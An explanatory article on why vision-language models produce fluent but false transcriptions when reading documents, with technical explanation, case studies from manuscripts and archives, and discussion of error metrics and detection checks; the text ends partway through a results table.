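# Why vision-language models fill in plausible but false text when they only partly read a document

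## How a vision-language model turns a page into text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to transcribe documents, but the transcriptions are sometimes fluent and false. *Not All VLMs Can Do OCR* describes a test of a small version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind. Given a page about the psychologist Thorndike's law of effect, the model returned sentences about a legal doctrine and a study postponed because a student fell ill.

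Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into machine-readable text. Engineers have attempted it since the 1910s, and by the 1950s machines were matching character shapes against stored templates. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the visible text and a reader should be able to verify every part of the output against the image. A traditional OCR system identifies characters or lines from the image and uses little or no general language modeling, whereas a VLM includes a large language model.

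That difference leads to a different kind of mistake, called hallucination. In OCR, this means linguistically plausible output that the image does not support, or even contradicts. The hallucinated text often fits the usual associations of something the model did recognise, such as a title, genre, place or period. The resulting passage is then stereotyped, though not necessarily in a social sense.

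### From page image to visual tokens

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe Gemma 3, which has a simple version of this design. The software first resizes the page to a square of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder, a neural network with about 400 million parameters, turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch and its surroundings look like. The model then averages the vectors in each four by four block of patches, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors. The connector, here a single linear projection, converts each of these to the size the language model uses. The 256 resulting vectors are the visual tokens.

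No component in this chain is designed specifically to identify letters. The language model gets all its information about the writing on the page from those 256 vectors, each of which covers 56 by 56 pixels. The psychology page held about 6,300 characters, or roughly 25 per vector. On a US Letter page squeezed into the square, a lowercase letter in ten-point type is about five pixels high. The Gemma 3 report says that the fixed size can make text unreadable and offers an optional remedy, Pan & Scan, which cuts the image into crops and encodes each one separately.

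Later models can represent a page with more tokens. Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs from Alibaba, accepts images at their own resolution and merges only a two-by-two block of visual features into each token, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 4 roughly keeps the page's proportions and lets the user set a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores at two of these settings on OmniDocBench 1.5, a benchmark of document pages where lower scores are better. Going from 280 to 1,120 tokens cut the largest model's error from 0.201 to 0.131 and the 12-billion-parameter model's from 0.408 to 0.164. Each model had the same knowledge of language at both settings, so the improvement came from the extra visual detail. However, the score covers all kinds of mistakes and does not measure invented text separately.

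The 12-billion-parameter model, unusually, has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a visual token, and the language model does all further processing of the image. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much the image raises the probability of the accompanying text. The gain was smaller for this model than for a larger Gemma 4 model with an encoder, at about the same number of visual tokens.

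### Writing one token at a time

The visual tokens then join the user's instruction in the input of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the Qwen 2.5 VL models: the patch vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token. A text token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them. The language model works as a decoder. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one (usually the most probable, or nearly so), and the chosen token joins the input for the next round. The probability of a whole transcription is therefore a product:

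p(text | image) = p(token 1 | image) × p(token 2 | image, token 1) × p(token 3 | image, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every factor after the first depends on both the image and the text already written. Attention, the mechanism by which the decoder weighs the items in its input, draws on both, but the procedure does not fix how much weight each gets. In the finished text, a token chosen by a narrow margin looks the same as one chosen by a wide margin.

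The language model usually comes first in training as well. Qwen3-VL starts from language models that Alibaba had already developed. Its training first adjusts only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of image captions, OCR data and similar material, and then adjusts all three parts together. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes another recent model, MOSS-VL, whose visual tokens never enter the text sequence. Twelve of the decoder's 48 layers access them through separate attention layers, and numerical gates control how much of the result gets through. Those gates start at zero, so the system begins training as a pure language model, and the image gains influence only as the gates open.

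A model built this way has a language prior, which means it gives some texts a higher probability than others before, or regardless of, what the image shows. The opposing influence is grounding, the output's dependence on visual evidence (the information the image gives the model about the text).

### How a traditional recogniser differs

Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, built a recogniser that still serves as the textbook case. It takes a cropped image of a word and converts it into a row of narrow columns, about one for every four pixels of width. For each column the network computes probabilities over a fixed alphabet plus a "blank" label, and the simplest decoding method takes the most probable label in each. A short rule then turns the labels into text: merge repeated labels, then delete the blanks. Sixteen columns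 labelled

--hh-e-l-ll-oo--

become "hello". The blank between the two groups of l's keeps the double letter from collapsing into one.

This arrangement limits the output to at most one character per column, so a crop 100 pixels wide yields at most about 25 characters, and every character has to come from the alphabet. Given a smudge, the system can produce gibberish but not a paragraph. The network uses neighbouring columns to help identify ambiguous shapes. Shi and his co-authors give the example of "il", where the difference in height helps distinguish the letters. This context comes only from the image, because the system never takes its own output as input.

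The contrast between specialised recognisers and VLMs is a matter of degree. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional mode that chooses the best match from a dictionary, which can turn a rare name into a common word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv6*, present a current system from the Chinese company Baidu that trains with a second, language-model-like branch and drops it in use. Some regularities of language probably remain in the part that both branches shared. On Baidu's own hallucination test, the largest version gave output free of invented content in 93.2% of cases, against 72.6% to 85.0% for four VLMs. The paper claims an "absence" of hallucination in specialised systems, which is too strong for a score of 93.2%, and the smallest version, at 86.8%, was only slightly better than the best VLM. Still, the specialised system did better than the VLMs, as its design would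 suggest.

### Expectation against sight

Bayes' rule gives a compact description of the pull between the language prior and the visual evidence:

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) × p(text)

The left side is the probability of a transcription given the page. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the image fits that transcription, and the second is the language prior. A transcription can be the most probable because the image fits it well, or because its prior is high enough to outweigh a poor fit.

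In an invented example, a page has the clear heading "Jerusalem" and the next word is "plumbers", but "pilgrims" is 50 times likelier after such a heading. If the print is clear, the image might favour "plumbers" by 1,000 to 1. Dividing 1,000 by 50 leaves odds of 20 to 1 for "plumbers", and the model gets the word right. If the print is blurred, the image might favour "plumbers" by only 5 to 1. The odds are then 50 to 5, or 10 to 1, for "pilgrims". The image still favours the right word, but too weakly to outweigh what the heading makes likely.

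How accurately a model reads a page depends on the evidence that reaches its decoder, which may be much weaker than the ink on the paper. A page that a person can read easily may be blurred for a model that has compressed 25 characters into one visual token.

One wrong word can make the model misread the next. Suppose the page continues with "repaired", in equally blurred print that favours "repaired" over "prayed" by 5 to 1. After "Jerusalem plumbers", "repaired" might be 20 times likelier than "prayed" before the image is considered, so the combined odds are 100 to 1 for the right word. But the model has written "pilgrims". After "Jerusalem pilgrims", "prayed" might be 100 times likelier than "repaired", so the same 5 to 1 from the image leaves odds of 20 to 1 for "prayed". The first error has led to a second, and "pilgrims prayed" will now favour a shrine over a cistern.

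A model that has begun writing false text can return to the words on the page if the print becomes clear again. Visual evidence that favours the true word by 1,000 to 1 outweighs a prior of 100 to 1 against it. This would explain how false passages can contain correct names and phrases. A VLM also has to find its place on the page before every token, which may become harder once the text it has written matches no line in the image, because that text gives little help in locating the next line. Li and colleagues list accumulated decoding errors in long outputs among the causes of hallucination and omission. Many recent systems cut the page into regions and transcribe each separately, which shortens the output and can confine some errors to one region.

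The formula describes how the models behave, but they are not known to calculate it. The decoder produces the probability of the next token directly, and it need not compute the two factors separately and multiply them. VLMs also make mistakes that an ideal Bayesian reader would not. A blank page is excellent evidence for an empty transcription, yet Li and colleagues report that olmOCR 2, a VLM for documents, hallucinated text on blank inputs. A software bug had kept blank pages out of its training data, so it had not learned what an empty page looks like. Fixing the bug and retraining left the benchmark scores unchanged, so the benchmark had not detected the problem.

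An experiment that separates the effect of language from that of letter shapes supports this description. *MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) reports a test on 112 English document pages in which the researchers shuffled a growing share of the words and typeset the pages again. The letters stayed as clear as before, but the surrounding words no longer helped identify them. Models that write token by token lost accuracy, while a diffusion decoder, which fills in many positions in parallel over several passes, kept nearly the same accuracy. The paper's own system uses such a decoder, so the researchers had an interest in this result.

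*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining 474 wrong readings by PARSeq, a specialised recogniser for words in photographs, on the hardest group of rare letter combinations. The errors resembled nearby strings from the training data, whereas they should have looked like noise if the model simply could not make out the letters. PARSeq is not a general-purpose VLM, so a decoder can evidently learn a prior towards familiar strings without a large language model. Attention also shifted towards the text already written as the letter combinations became rarer. This is weaker evidence, because the measure concerns how widely attention spreads and does not directly show what determined the output.

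Better visual evidence should help a model read scrambled text, and in one case cited by Li and colleagues, it did. The vision encoder of MonkeyOCRv2 was trained to reconstruct the pixels of document images as well as their text. At a low input resolution, this raised recognition accuracy on scrambled text from 55.4% to 72.1%.

### Why the prior usually helps

The language prior is also useful. Old documents have faded ink, torn edges and letters that run together, and people read them by knowing which words are likely. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) say in *When Low CER is Not Enough* that VLMs have the same advantage on degraded or ambiguous text, where context can supply what is missing from the image.

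The invented example also shows how much the prior can help. Take 51 blurred pages headed "Jerusalem", of which 50 continue with "pilgrims" and one with "plumbers". A reader who relied on the print alone, at odds of 5 to 1, would get about one page in six wrong, or eight to nine pages. A reader who also used the prior would write "pilgrims" every time and make one mistake. This is much more accurate, but the mistake falls on the only page with something unexpected in it, which may be the page a historian would most want to find.

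### Kinds of error and how to count them

Gardella and colleagues make a working distinction between recognition errors and hallucinations. A recognition error is a misreading caused by similar shapes, such as "c" for "e". A hallucination is a word that fits the context but has no basis in the image.

Hallucination takes several forms. Rewriting replaces a legible but unlikely word with a likely word it resembles, as when a model silently corrects a spelling mistake. The output then no longer records what the writer wrote. DAISY's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a study of document conversion tools, calls this habit "editorialising" and reports it in every tool it examined that has a language model. In a stereotyped passage, the model supplies whole phrases or sentences typical of the subject. In a repetition loop, the model writes the same words again and again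 because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Source Library, a project that transcribes and translates old books, recorded a loop of nearly 16,000 characters for a single manuscript page. Gardella and colleagues group such loops with incomplete transcriptions because the model leaves the rest of the page unread.

These invented lines show the differences:

| Error | Text on the page | Output |
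|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Jerusalem plumbers repaired the cistern | Jerusalem plumbcrs repaired the cistern |
| Rewriting | Jerusalem plumers repaired the cistern | Jerusalem plumbers repaired the cistern |
| Stereotyped passage | Jerusalem plumbers repaired the cistern | Jerusalem pilgrims prayed at the holy places |
| Repetition loop | Jerusalem plumbers repaired the cistern | Jerusalem plumbers repaired the repaired the repaired the |

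Errors caused by a word's shape are not always easy to distinguish from errors caused by the model's expectations. "Plumbers" and "pilgrims" have the same length and the same first and last letters, so a swap between them could come partly from shape as well as from expectation. Often the only way to tell is to look at the image, and sometimes even that isn't enough.

The usual measures of accuracy don't reflect these distinctions. The character error rate (CER) is the number of characters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words. Both require a correct transcription to compare with, which Source Library lacks for most of its more than 17,000 books. Both can exceed 100%. If a loop adds 6,000 characters to an otherwise perfect transcription of a 2,000-character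 page, the CER is 300%.

A changed surname sits at the other end of the scale. Suppose that same page has 330 words and names a man called Pereira, and the model writes "Ferreira". One substitution and one deletion repair the damage:

CER = 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1%, and WER = 1 ÷ 330 ≈ 0.3%

Ten harmless confusions of "c" and "e" would make the character error rate (CER) five times as high, but readers would still know whom the document was about.

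## Hebrew, Tibetan and psychology pages: the right subject, the wrong text

Some of the clearest examples of stereotyped passages come from tests that Source Library ran in 2026 on pages from its own collection. According to the Embassy of the Free Mind's *Digital Collection*, Source Library is an initiative of the Embassy, a museum and library in Amsterdam, and also draws on scans from the Vatican, the Bodleian and other large libraries. Practitioners ran the tests to choose a model for their own books, often using only a few pages and about three runs per model. Derek Lomas, who directs the research, explains in Source Library's *How These Notes Are Made* that AI models search the material and draft the posts, and that some posts go out with little editing. Some of the posts' conclusions conflict with their own figures. The posts are most reliable where they compare a model's output with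 a published text.

### A page of Hebrew magic

The *Key of Solomon* is a handbook of ritual magic. Source Library has scans of a Hebrew manuscript of it, *Sepher Maphteah Shelomo*, and gave page 96 to two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Flash wrote about 590 characters, while Flash Lite wrote 15,957, with exactly the same text on each of three runs.

In Flash's version, translated into English, the reader must take "a disc of pure silver", engrave divine names on both sides and wear it round the neck. In Flash Lite's version, the reader must make a ring "on Thursday in the first hour of the day". The text soon reaches the sentence "this is a great secret hidden from all the wise of heart" and repeats it for thousands of characters.

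Both versions contain AGLA, an abbreviation of a Hebrew prayer that serves as a divine name in magical texts, and an instruction to engrave "these names". Flash Lite probably read those words. It could have produced the ring, the lucky hour and the secret for the wise from them alone, since all three are typical of Jewish magical writing. But nobody transcribed the page by hand, so we can only judge what it contains by where the two machine readings overlap. The length of Flash Lite's version is better evidence of invention, because a page of this size cannot hold thousands of characters of the same sentence. Source Library suspects that repeated divine names started the loop. Flash's version has AGLA three times in a row, and if the manuscript does too, Flash Lite had a pattern to continue.

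Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive of the three models, did no better. It wrote 10,165 characters for the same page, and 16,400 for a manuscript page of the Kabbalistic work *Asis rimonim*, where Flash wrote 660. Source Library concluded that handwriting triggers the fault and that all three models handle printed Hebrew correctly. The second claim conflicts with its own figures, since Flash wrote 619 characters for a printed page of the *Sefer ha-bahir* and Flash Lite wrote 4,502. Pro did well on a printed Passover Haggadah of 1526, but the passage is so familiar that the model could have reproduced it from memory. Handwriting probably makes invention more likely, but the models can also invent text for printed pages.

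### Inventions that a published text exposes

Source Library's *Can AI Read Cuneiform?* (2026) gives firmer evidence, because scholars have published transliterations of the clay tablets it uses. One is a receipt of about 2100 BCE from Drehem, in present-day Iraq. Given a photograph, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the language as Sumerian, the genre as administrative and the period as the Third Dynasty of Ur. It then wrote eight lines, in the standard scholarly notation, of which none was right:

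| Published reading | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| 2 fattened sheep | fresh apples |
| day 7 | from the onion field |
| from Abbasaga | fresh apples |
| Ahuwer | to the palace |
| received | delivered |
| month: Festival of Ninazu | via Lu-Ninshubur |
| year: Enmahgalanna was installed | month: Sowing |
| | year: Shu-Suen became king |

The model reported its confidence as 0.95 and added a note that in Umma, another Sumerian city, "apples were frequently intercropped in onion gardens". It had recognised the kind of document. Thousands of such receipts survive, and most name a commodity, the people involved, a transaction, a month and a year. The output has a likely entry for each of these, in roughly the right order.

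The link is easier to trace on another tablet, which holds medical prescriptions and comes from the library of the Assyrian king Ashurbanipal at Nineveh. Gemini correctly read the museum's fragment numbers in the photograph, but instead of the prescriptions it transcribed part of *Enūma Eliš*, the Babylonian creation epic and one of the most famous works from that library.

Source Library then asked the model for individual signs instead of a transliteration. For the medical tablet, the model returned 40 lines, mostly marked as damaged, and its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.65. The output for the sheep receipt did not improve in the same way, since it now suggested a receipt for grain.

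A false passage can also start with an ordinary misreading. Source Library's *The Fish-Voiced Priest* (2026) is about a tenth-century Greek alchemical manuscript in which a priest describes a vision. In the standard edition, which Berthelot and Ruelle transcribed from this manuscript, he answers "in a thin voice", *ischnophōnōs*, and says "I am Ion, the priest of the inner sanctuaries". The model read *ichthyophōnos*, "fish-voiced", and continued with "Leave me be, O priest, I who am the honey-sweetened one". The two Greek words have ten letters each and differ in four. "Fish-voiced" is an unlikely description of a priest, so the first mistake looks more like a recognition error than a stereotype.

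After that mistake, the model replaced the speaker's name with a plea. The output then followed the manuscript again, and in both versions someone runs up at dawn and cuts the speaker apart. The model also added a footnote saying the strange word was "likely referring to a silent or aquatic-themed initiate". Initiates and secret rites are common in writing about ancient alchemy, so the model used that association to explain a word that isn't in the manuscript. The scan was also poor, at 892 by 1,143 pixels for a page with two dense columns.

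The prompt can determine which kind of error a model makes. Printers have long used Rashi type, a semi-cursive Hebrew typeface, for rabbinic literature. It has the same alphabet as ordinary square Hebrew, but many letters look quite different. Source Library's *The Rashi Problem* (2026) compares Gemini Flash's readings of a page from the *Zohar*, the central work of Kabbalah, with the text on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. With an older prompt, the model confused letters and turned the Aramaic for "in suffering" into a form of the Hebrew word for "girl", but much of the passage was still recognisable.

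A newer, more elaborate prompt led the model to treat the print as handwriting. Where the page quotes Rabbi Shimon on people who are used to suffering, the output began with a formula praising God's name for ever, then cycled through Hebrew words for "blows", "advantage" and "discipline". The model had recognised Hebrew letters and a religious book, and it made up pious Hebrew text. A third prompt, stating that the page used Rashi type, stopped the model from inventing text, but the output still had wrong words and missing phrases.

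Newer models read this typeface much better. In November 2026, Shmidman, Taurog and colleagues (2026), in *DictaRashi*, tested eight of them on 1,120 lines from scanned books. Claude Fable 5.2 had a character error rate of 2.90% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.85%, while the other six ranged from 4.42% to 18.30%. The researchers' own specialised recogniser reached 0.86%. They sent each line separately, partly to stop the models from reciting memorised text. A single line also leaves little room for a false passage, so these scores don't measure how often the same models invent text on whole pages.

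*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Outside Source Library, 2026) reports a similar problem with handwritten court records. Gemini 3 Pro produced acceptable transcriptions of three cases and no output for two. For the other nine, it wrote text that appears nowhere in the manuscript.

Models can also invent text when the print is clear and modern. The psychology page in *Not All VLMs Can Do OCR* comes from a 1997 article by E. Tory Higgins, but Gemma 3 wrote about a legal doctrine and a sick student. It evidently drew on the academic setting and the word "law" in Thorndike's "law of effect", the principle that behaviour with satisfying results tends to recur. The word probably led to the legal doctrine, and the student probably came from the association between academic psychology and studies with students. Only 4.4% of Gemma 3's words agreed with the output of GLM-OCR, a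 small model trained for OCR. GLM-OCR's output is a reasonable standard because it agreed almost completely with the text stored in the PDF file.

A small Gemma 4 model stayed closer to the page, with 47.8% agreement. It changed the "law of effect" to the "law of fit", Gollwitzer to "Golliver" and Bargh to "Bergh". Qwen2.5-VL reached 97.6%, so not all general-purpose models have this fault. The post suggests that the Gemma models understood the page and then composed a response, whereas the others copied it. A simpler explanation for Gemma 3 is that it compresses a page into so few visual tokens that it may never have had the letters in usable form. The test used one page and one run per model, and didn't vary the number of visual tokens.

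### How little a model needs to recognise

*CHURRO* (2025), a paper on reading historical documents, gives a very simple example of a stereotyped passage. A model given an eighteenth-century Dutch letter recognised the genre and merely named it, producing text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

In Source Library's *Benchmarking AI OCR on 232,000 Pages of Bhutanese Buddhist Manuscripts* (2026), Flash Lite got the broad setting right but the subject wrong. The page comes from an astrological work in cursive Tibetan script, about a calendar that combines elements and animals in a 60-year cycle. Flash Lite produced what Source Library describes as a "ritual manual for weather control", in coherent Buddhist vocabulary. The post does not print the output, so we can't tell which words led to that subject. Flash Lite probably made only a general association between Tibetan script and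 Buddhist ritual. Nobody transcribed this page by hand either, so the evidence against Flash Lite is that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 produced texts that were 89.4% alike, and that Opus identified the page as astrology.

The hieroglyph tests help separate seeing a sign from writing down the right character. Source Library's *Can AI Read Hieroglyphs?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on three clearly printed pages from an 1896 textbook that gives the pronunciation below the signs. When asked to transcribe the signs directly, the model wrote real hieroglyphs in believable sequences, but most were wrong. Asking for the catalogue numbers that Egyptologists use made the results worse. When Source Library showed the model its own answer beside the image and asked for corrections, the model changed a few details but left the main errors.

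The best results came from a prompt that made the model describe each sign before naming it. It often described the signs correctly, for example as an owl, a seated man or a ripple of water. But it often chose the wrong character for a sign it had described correctly, and it sometimes listed 35 signs for a line of 20. Source Library concludes that the model recognizes the pictures well enough but has had too few examples linking them to their computer codes. That is consistent with the correct descriptions but doesn't explain the 15 extra signs.

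*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency to write something familiar in a much larger experiment, which tested 14 models on text in 158 writing systems. On average, the models answered in the correct script 12.5% of the time and in a different, recognisable script 68.4% of the time. They produced meaningless characters in another 13.1% of cases and returned nothing in 6.0%. They often wrote Coptic as Greek and Syriac as Arabic, in each case substituting a better-known related script. One model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42.1% of the time, so training can evidently make empty answers more common.

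Kargaran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image, but accuracy stayed the same for 125 of 149 scripts. A hint can't give a model an ability it lacks, so naming the typeface may have helped with the *Zohar* because Gemini could already read Hebrew letters to some extent.

### Famous authors and known periods

A model that recognises an author can use that author's style, as well as the language, to predict the text. In *AI v. Tagore*, Mitra (2026) gave Gemini two manuscripts by the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore, the first of them a well-known song. Gemini named Tagore before it began transcribing the song and got the opening lines nearly right. Mitra suspects that identifying the author helped. But some later mistakes looked like misread letters, so Mitra doubts that Gemini was only reciting the song from memory.

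Given an obscure poem in handwriting that was harder to read, Gemini read the first line correctly and then wrote what Mitra calls "Pseudo-Tagore". It changed *bideshini*, "the foreign woman", to *binodini*, "she who delights". Later in the published poem, a bird from the poet's past hears a call and answers it. Gemini instead wrote about thick clouds on a day in Shravan, a rainy-season month Tagore liked to write about, although an earlier line had mentioned spring. The opening line and Tagore's style explain the tone, but the clouds have no basis in the poem.

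Mitra also tried to test the language prior directly by handwriting a short story twice, once in standard Bengali and once in a mixture of dialect and learned Sanskrit words. Gemini read the standard version almost perfectly but made three mistakes in the other. In one, it replaced *namti*, a dialect form for "come down", with *pranati*, a learned word for "obeisance" that suits the Sanskrit words around it. The handwriting and the story were the same, so unfamiliar wording is the most likely cause. But the test covered only a few sentences, and some of the words may have been harder to make out.

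A document's period can have the same effect as its author. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library, covers five clippings from 1945 Chinese newspapers. The print is legible, but the columns run from right to left and wrap around other items. GPT-5 read the headline of an article about re-educating Japanese prisoners but failed to follow the columns. It wrote a general ten-point list of policies, including modern terms that were not in the article. A headline about an official programme makes such a list likely.

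Gemini 3 followed the columns better but changed a phrase about staging plays on "Japanese Bandit Atrocities" to "Daily Meaningful Plays". The library's researchers attribute this to safety training that steers the model away from violent language. The language prior is a simpler explanation. The character 日 begins both 日寇, a wartime term for the Japanese invaders, and 日常, "daily", which is far more common today, and the second characters look somewhat alike. HKUST Library didn't test the two explanations against each other, for example by using equally unusual but harmless words.

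The text a model expects is sometimes the text on the page, so an accurate transcription may not show that the model read it. In Source Library's cuneiform tests, Gemini accurately transcribed the "eye for an eye" law from the Code of Hammurabi. Textbooks reproduce that law so often that Gemini may have needed only to recognise the monument.

### Why agreement between runs proves little

Without a correct transcription to compare against, one can run the model several times and see whether the results match. Source Library's post on the Bhutanese manuscripts proposed the modal consistency rate, the share of runs that give the most common output, as its main sign of quality, with 100% meaning "High confidence". Flash Lite scored 100% on the *Key of Solomon* page.

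The reason is a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Source Library set it to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. The same image, prompt and model should then give the same probabilities, and so the same text, whether or not the text is true. Tiny numerical differences between runs can still change which token is most probable when two are nearly tied, which may be why Flash varied even at zero. A second run mostly repeats the first calculation, so it adds no evidence about the page.

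Source Library then raised the temperature to 0.3, and Flash Lite's consistency on Hebrew fell from 100% to 33%, the lowest value possible with three runs. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the model invented text, because a single different letter makes two outputs count as different. Flash's readings of Sanskrit pages had a consistency of only 44%, although the runs shared 98.3% of their characters.

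Giving the model a new photograph is a better test, because the visual evidence changes a little. A scanning error had left Source Library with two photographs of many printed pages, and Source Library's *How Consistent Is AI OCR?* (2026) compares the transcriptions of 1,448 such pairs. The median disagreement was 1.8% of characters. The post treats this as the lowest possible error rate, but the true minimum is about half of it. If two transcriptions of equal length differ in 1.8% of their characters, one of them could be perfect and the other could contain all the mistakes:

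average error ≥ disagreement ÷ 2 = 0.9%

Comparing two transcriptions can't give a maximum error rate, because they can share any number of mistakes. The Greek alchemical manuscript gave a much worse result. Source Library transcribed its 393 text pages twice from the same images, and the two versions agreed on only about 62% of words. By the same reasoning, at least about 19% of the words are wrong, averaged across the two versions.

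Comparing a transcription with its translation has a similar weakness. Source Library turned both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how close they were. The faulty *Zohar* page scored 0.884, well above the 0.80 needed to pass. The comparison doesn't include the page itself, so a faithful translation of an invented passage will still match it closely.

*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check that uses small changes to the image. The model reads the original and four versions that are slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. The software discards any reading too long for the space the writing occupies, then releases a transcription only if at least half of the remaining readings match exactly and the others are similar. The idea is that text with little support in the image will often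 change when the image does.

Without the check, one small VLM produced about 101 outputs with a CER of 200% or more on 3,000 pictures of single words. The check withheld 10.5% of the pictures and let through only about one of these outputs. When the researchers instead used the model's own confidence to release a similar share, about 2% of the released outputs were that bad. The check caught runaway text much better than ordinary mistakes, and only 76.7% of the readings that passed it were exactly right. Its performance is still unknown on whole pages, where the model has more context from which to build a false passage.

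### What output length can catch

Length is easier to check. Flash Lite's output for the *Key of Solomon* page was 27 times as long as Flash's, which is enough to flag the page without anyone reading Hebrew. Source Library suggests running the cheap model on everything, then rerunning any page whose output is more than three times the collection's median length. This should find most long loops.

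A length check will miss invented text of normal length. The false receipt for apples has eight lines, and the real one for sheep has seven. Short output can also be false. Gemma 3 wrote 3,272 characters for the psychology page, about half its true length, and nearly all of them were wrong. A check should therefore flag pages that come out too short as well as too long. Even then, a difference in length between two models' outputs doesn't show which one is wrong, because the shorter one may have left out half the page.

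### Whether thinking cures the fault

Some models can write reasoning tokens before they answer, a feature called thinking. Source Library described it as "the cure" after trying it on the same page of the *Key of Solomon*:

| Model and setting | Thinking tokens | Characters in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 0 | 10,117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 2,997 | 1,009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking and high image resolution | 7,680 | 566 |
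| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, default | 0 | 10,096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, thinking | 7,679 | 573 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 7,681 | 622 |

Flash has thinking turned on by default, which could explain why it had never looped on this page. Thinking did stop the loop in these runs, but the evidence that it also made the text correct is poor. With thinking on, Pro wrote about a "clean pottery vessel" and a piece of lead to tie to a sick person's arm, while Flash wrote about a silver disc to wear round the neck. Source Library accepts both as the real content of the page, but at least one is wrong unless the two models transcribed different parts of it.

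Both texts could be pastiches. They share engraved names and protective objects, but any page of this book might mention those, and Flash's three original runs gave three different texts. Without a human transcription, we can't rule out that the shorter outputs are just shorter pastiches.

Another doubt is that three models stopped thinking within a few tokens of 7,680, not far below the 8,192-token budget Source Library had set. The test doesn't rule out that a single limit on thinking and answer together caused this and also cut the answers short.

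Source Library's own results on other scripts suggest that thinking is not a general cure. Gemini 3 Flash produced the receipt for apples and the false hieroglyphs. If it thinks on every transcription, as Source Library reports, thinking prevented neither error. On another cuneiform tablet, Flash used 15,587 thinking tokens and wrote a repetitive survey of fields in which 12.2% of the signs matched the published text. In a later test of that tablet, Gemini 3 Pro repeated one sign more than 400 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 thinking tokens and returned nothing. Raising the temperature to 1.0 ended both failures, but most of the signs were still wrong.

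Thinking before answering has had equally uneven results elsewhere. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a test in which models had to say which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed, so knowledge of language was little help. Thinking raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and Gemini's from 43.0% to 64.4%, while Claude gained 2.6 percentage points and GPT lost 3.7. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that turning thinking on barely changed how faithfully two small Qwen models copied text, because they produced no actual reasoning. HKUST Library had told its models to map the layout before transcribing, but they still invented text.

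Source Library now relies on Berthelot and Ruelle's printed edition for the Greek manuscript. It has matched 195 of the manuscript's leaves to pages in that edition, and it shows readers the edition's text first, with the model's version marked as an aid. The two *Zohar* editions in Rashi type carry a warning not to trust the transcription.

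## Uruguayan dictatorship files: invented names and swapped countries

The tests on Hebrew and cuneiform used only a few pages, and some had no correct transcription to compare with the output. A study that Gardella and colleagues published in July 2026 provides stronger evidence. They ran 17 open-source OCR systems on 175 pages of records from the dictatorship that ruled Uruguay from 1973 to 1985 and had a reference transcription for every page.

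### The Berrutti archive

The pages come from the Berrutti archive, a microfilm collection of more than 3 million pages, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. According to rwr.fm's *Relatives of people disappeared by the dictatorship in Uruguay launch software*, the archive is named after Azucena Berrutti, the defence minister whose administration found the files. They were discovered at a military site in 2006. INDDHH (2023), Uruguay's national human rights institution, announced that the rolls would be the first material in a new public repository. INDDHH is also legally responsible for searching for people who disappeared after the state detained them, so a name or a country in these files may be evidence in an ongoing search.

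The scans are hard to read because many pages have heavy noise and each pixel is either black or white, so a faint stroke either disappears or comes out as dark as a firm one. *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (2025) describes how the 175 pages became a public dataset. The researchers chose pages that comply with Uruguay's data protection law, and someone graded the quality of each page by eye as high, medium or low.

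Gardella and colleagues tested four traditional OCR systems, ten VLMs built for documents and three general-purpose VLMs. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models that run on local machines, which ruled out Gemini, GPT and Claude. For models that accept free-form instructions, they wrote a prompt describing the page as a typewritten document from the Uruguayan dictatorship. They instructed these models to preserve the spelling, dates and numbers, to invent nothing, and to write *ilegible* ("illegible") only where they could not read the text. Systems with a fixed prompt used that instead.

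### Excellent pages and terrible ones

These are the character and word error rates (CER and WER) for eight of the 18 results. Qwen 3.6 appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without reasoning.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
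| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
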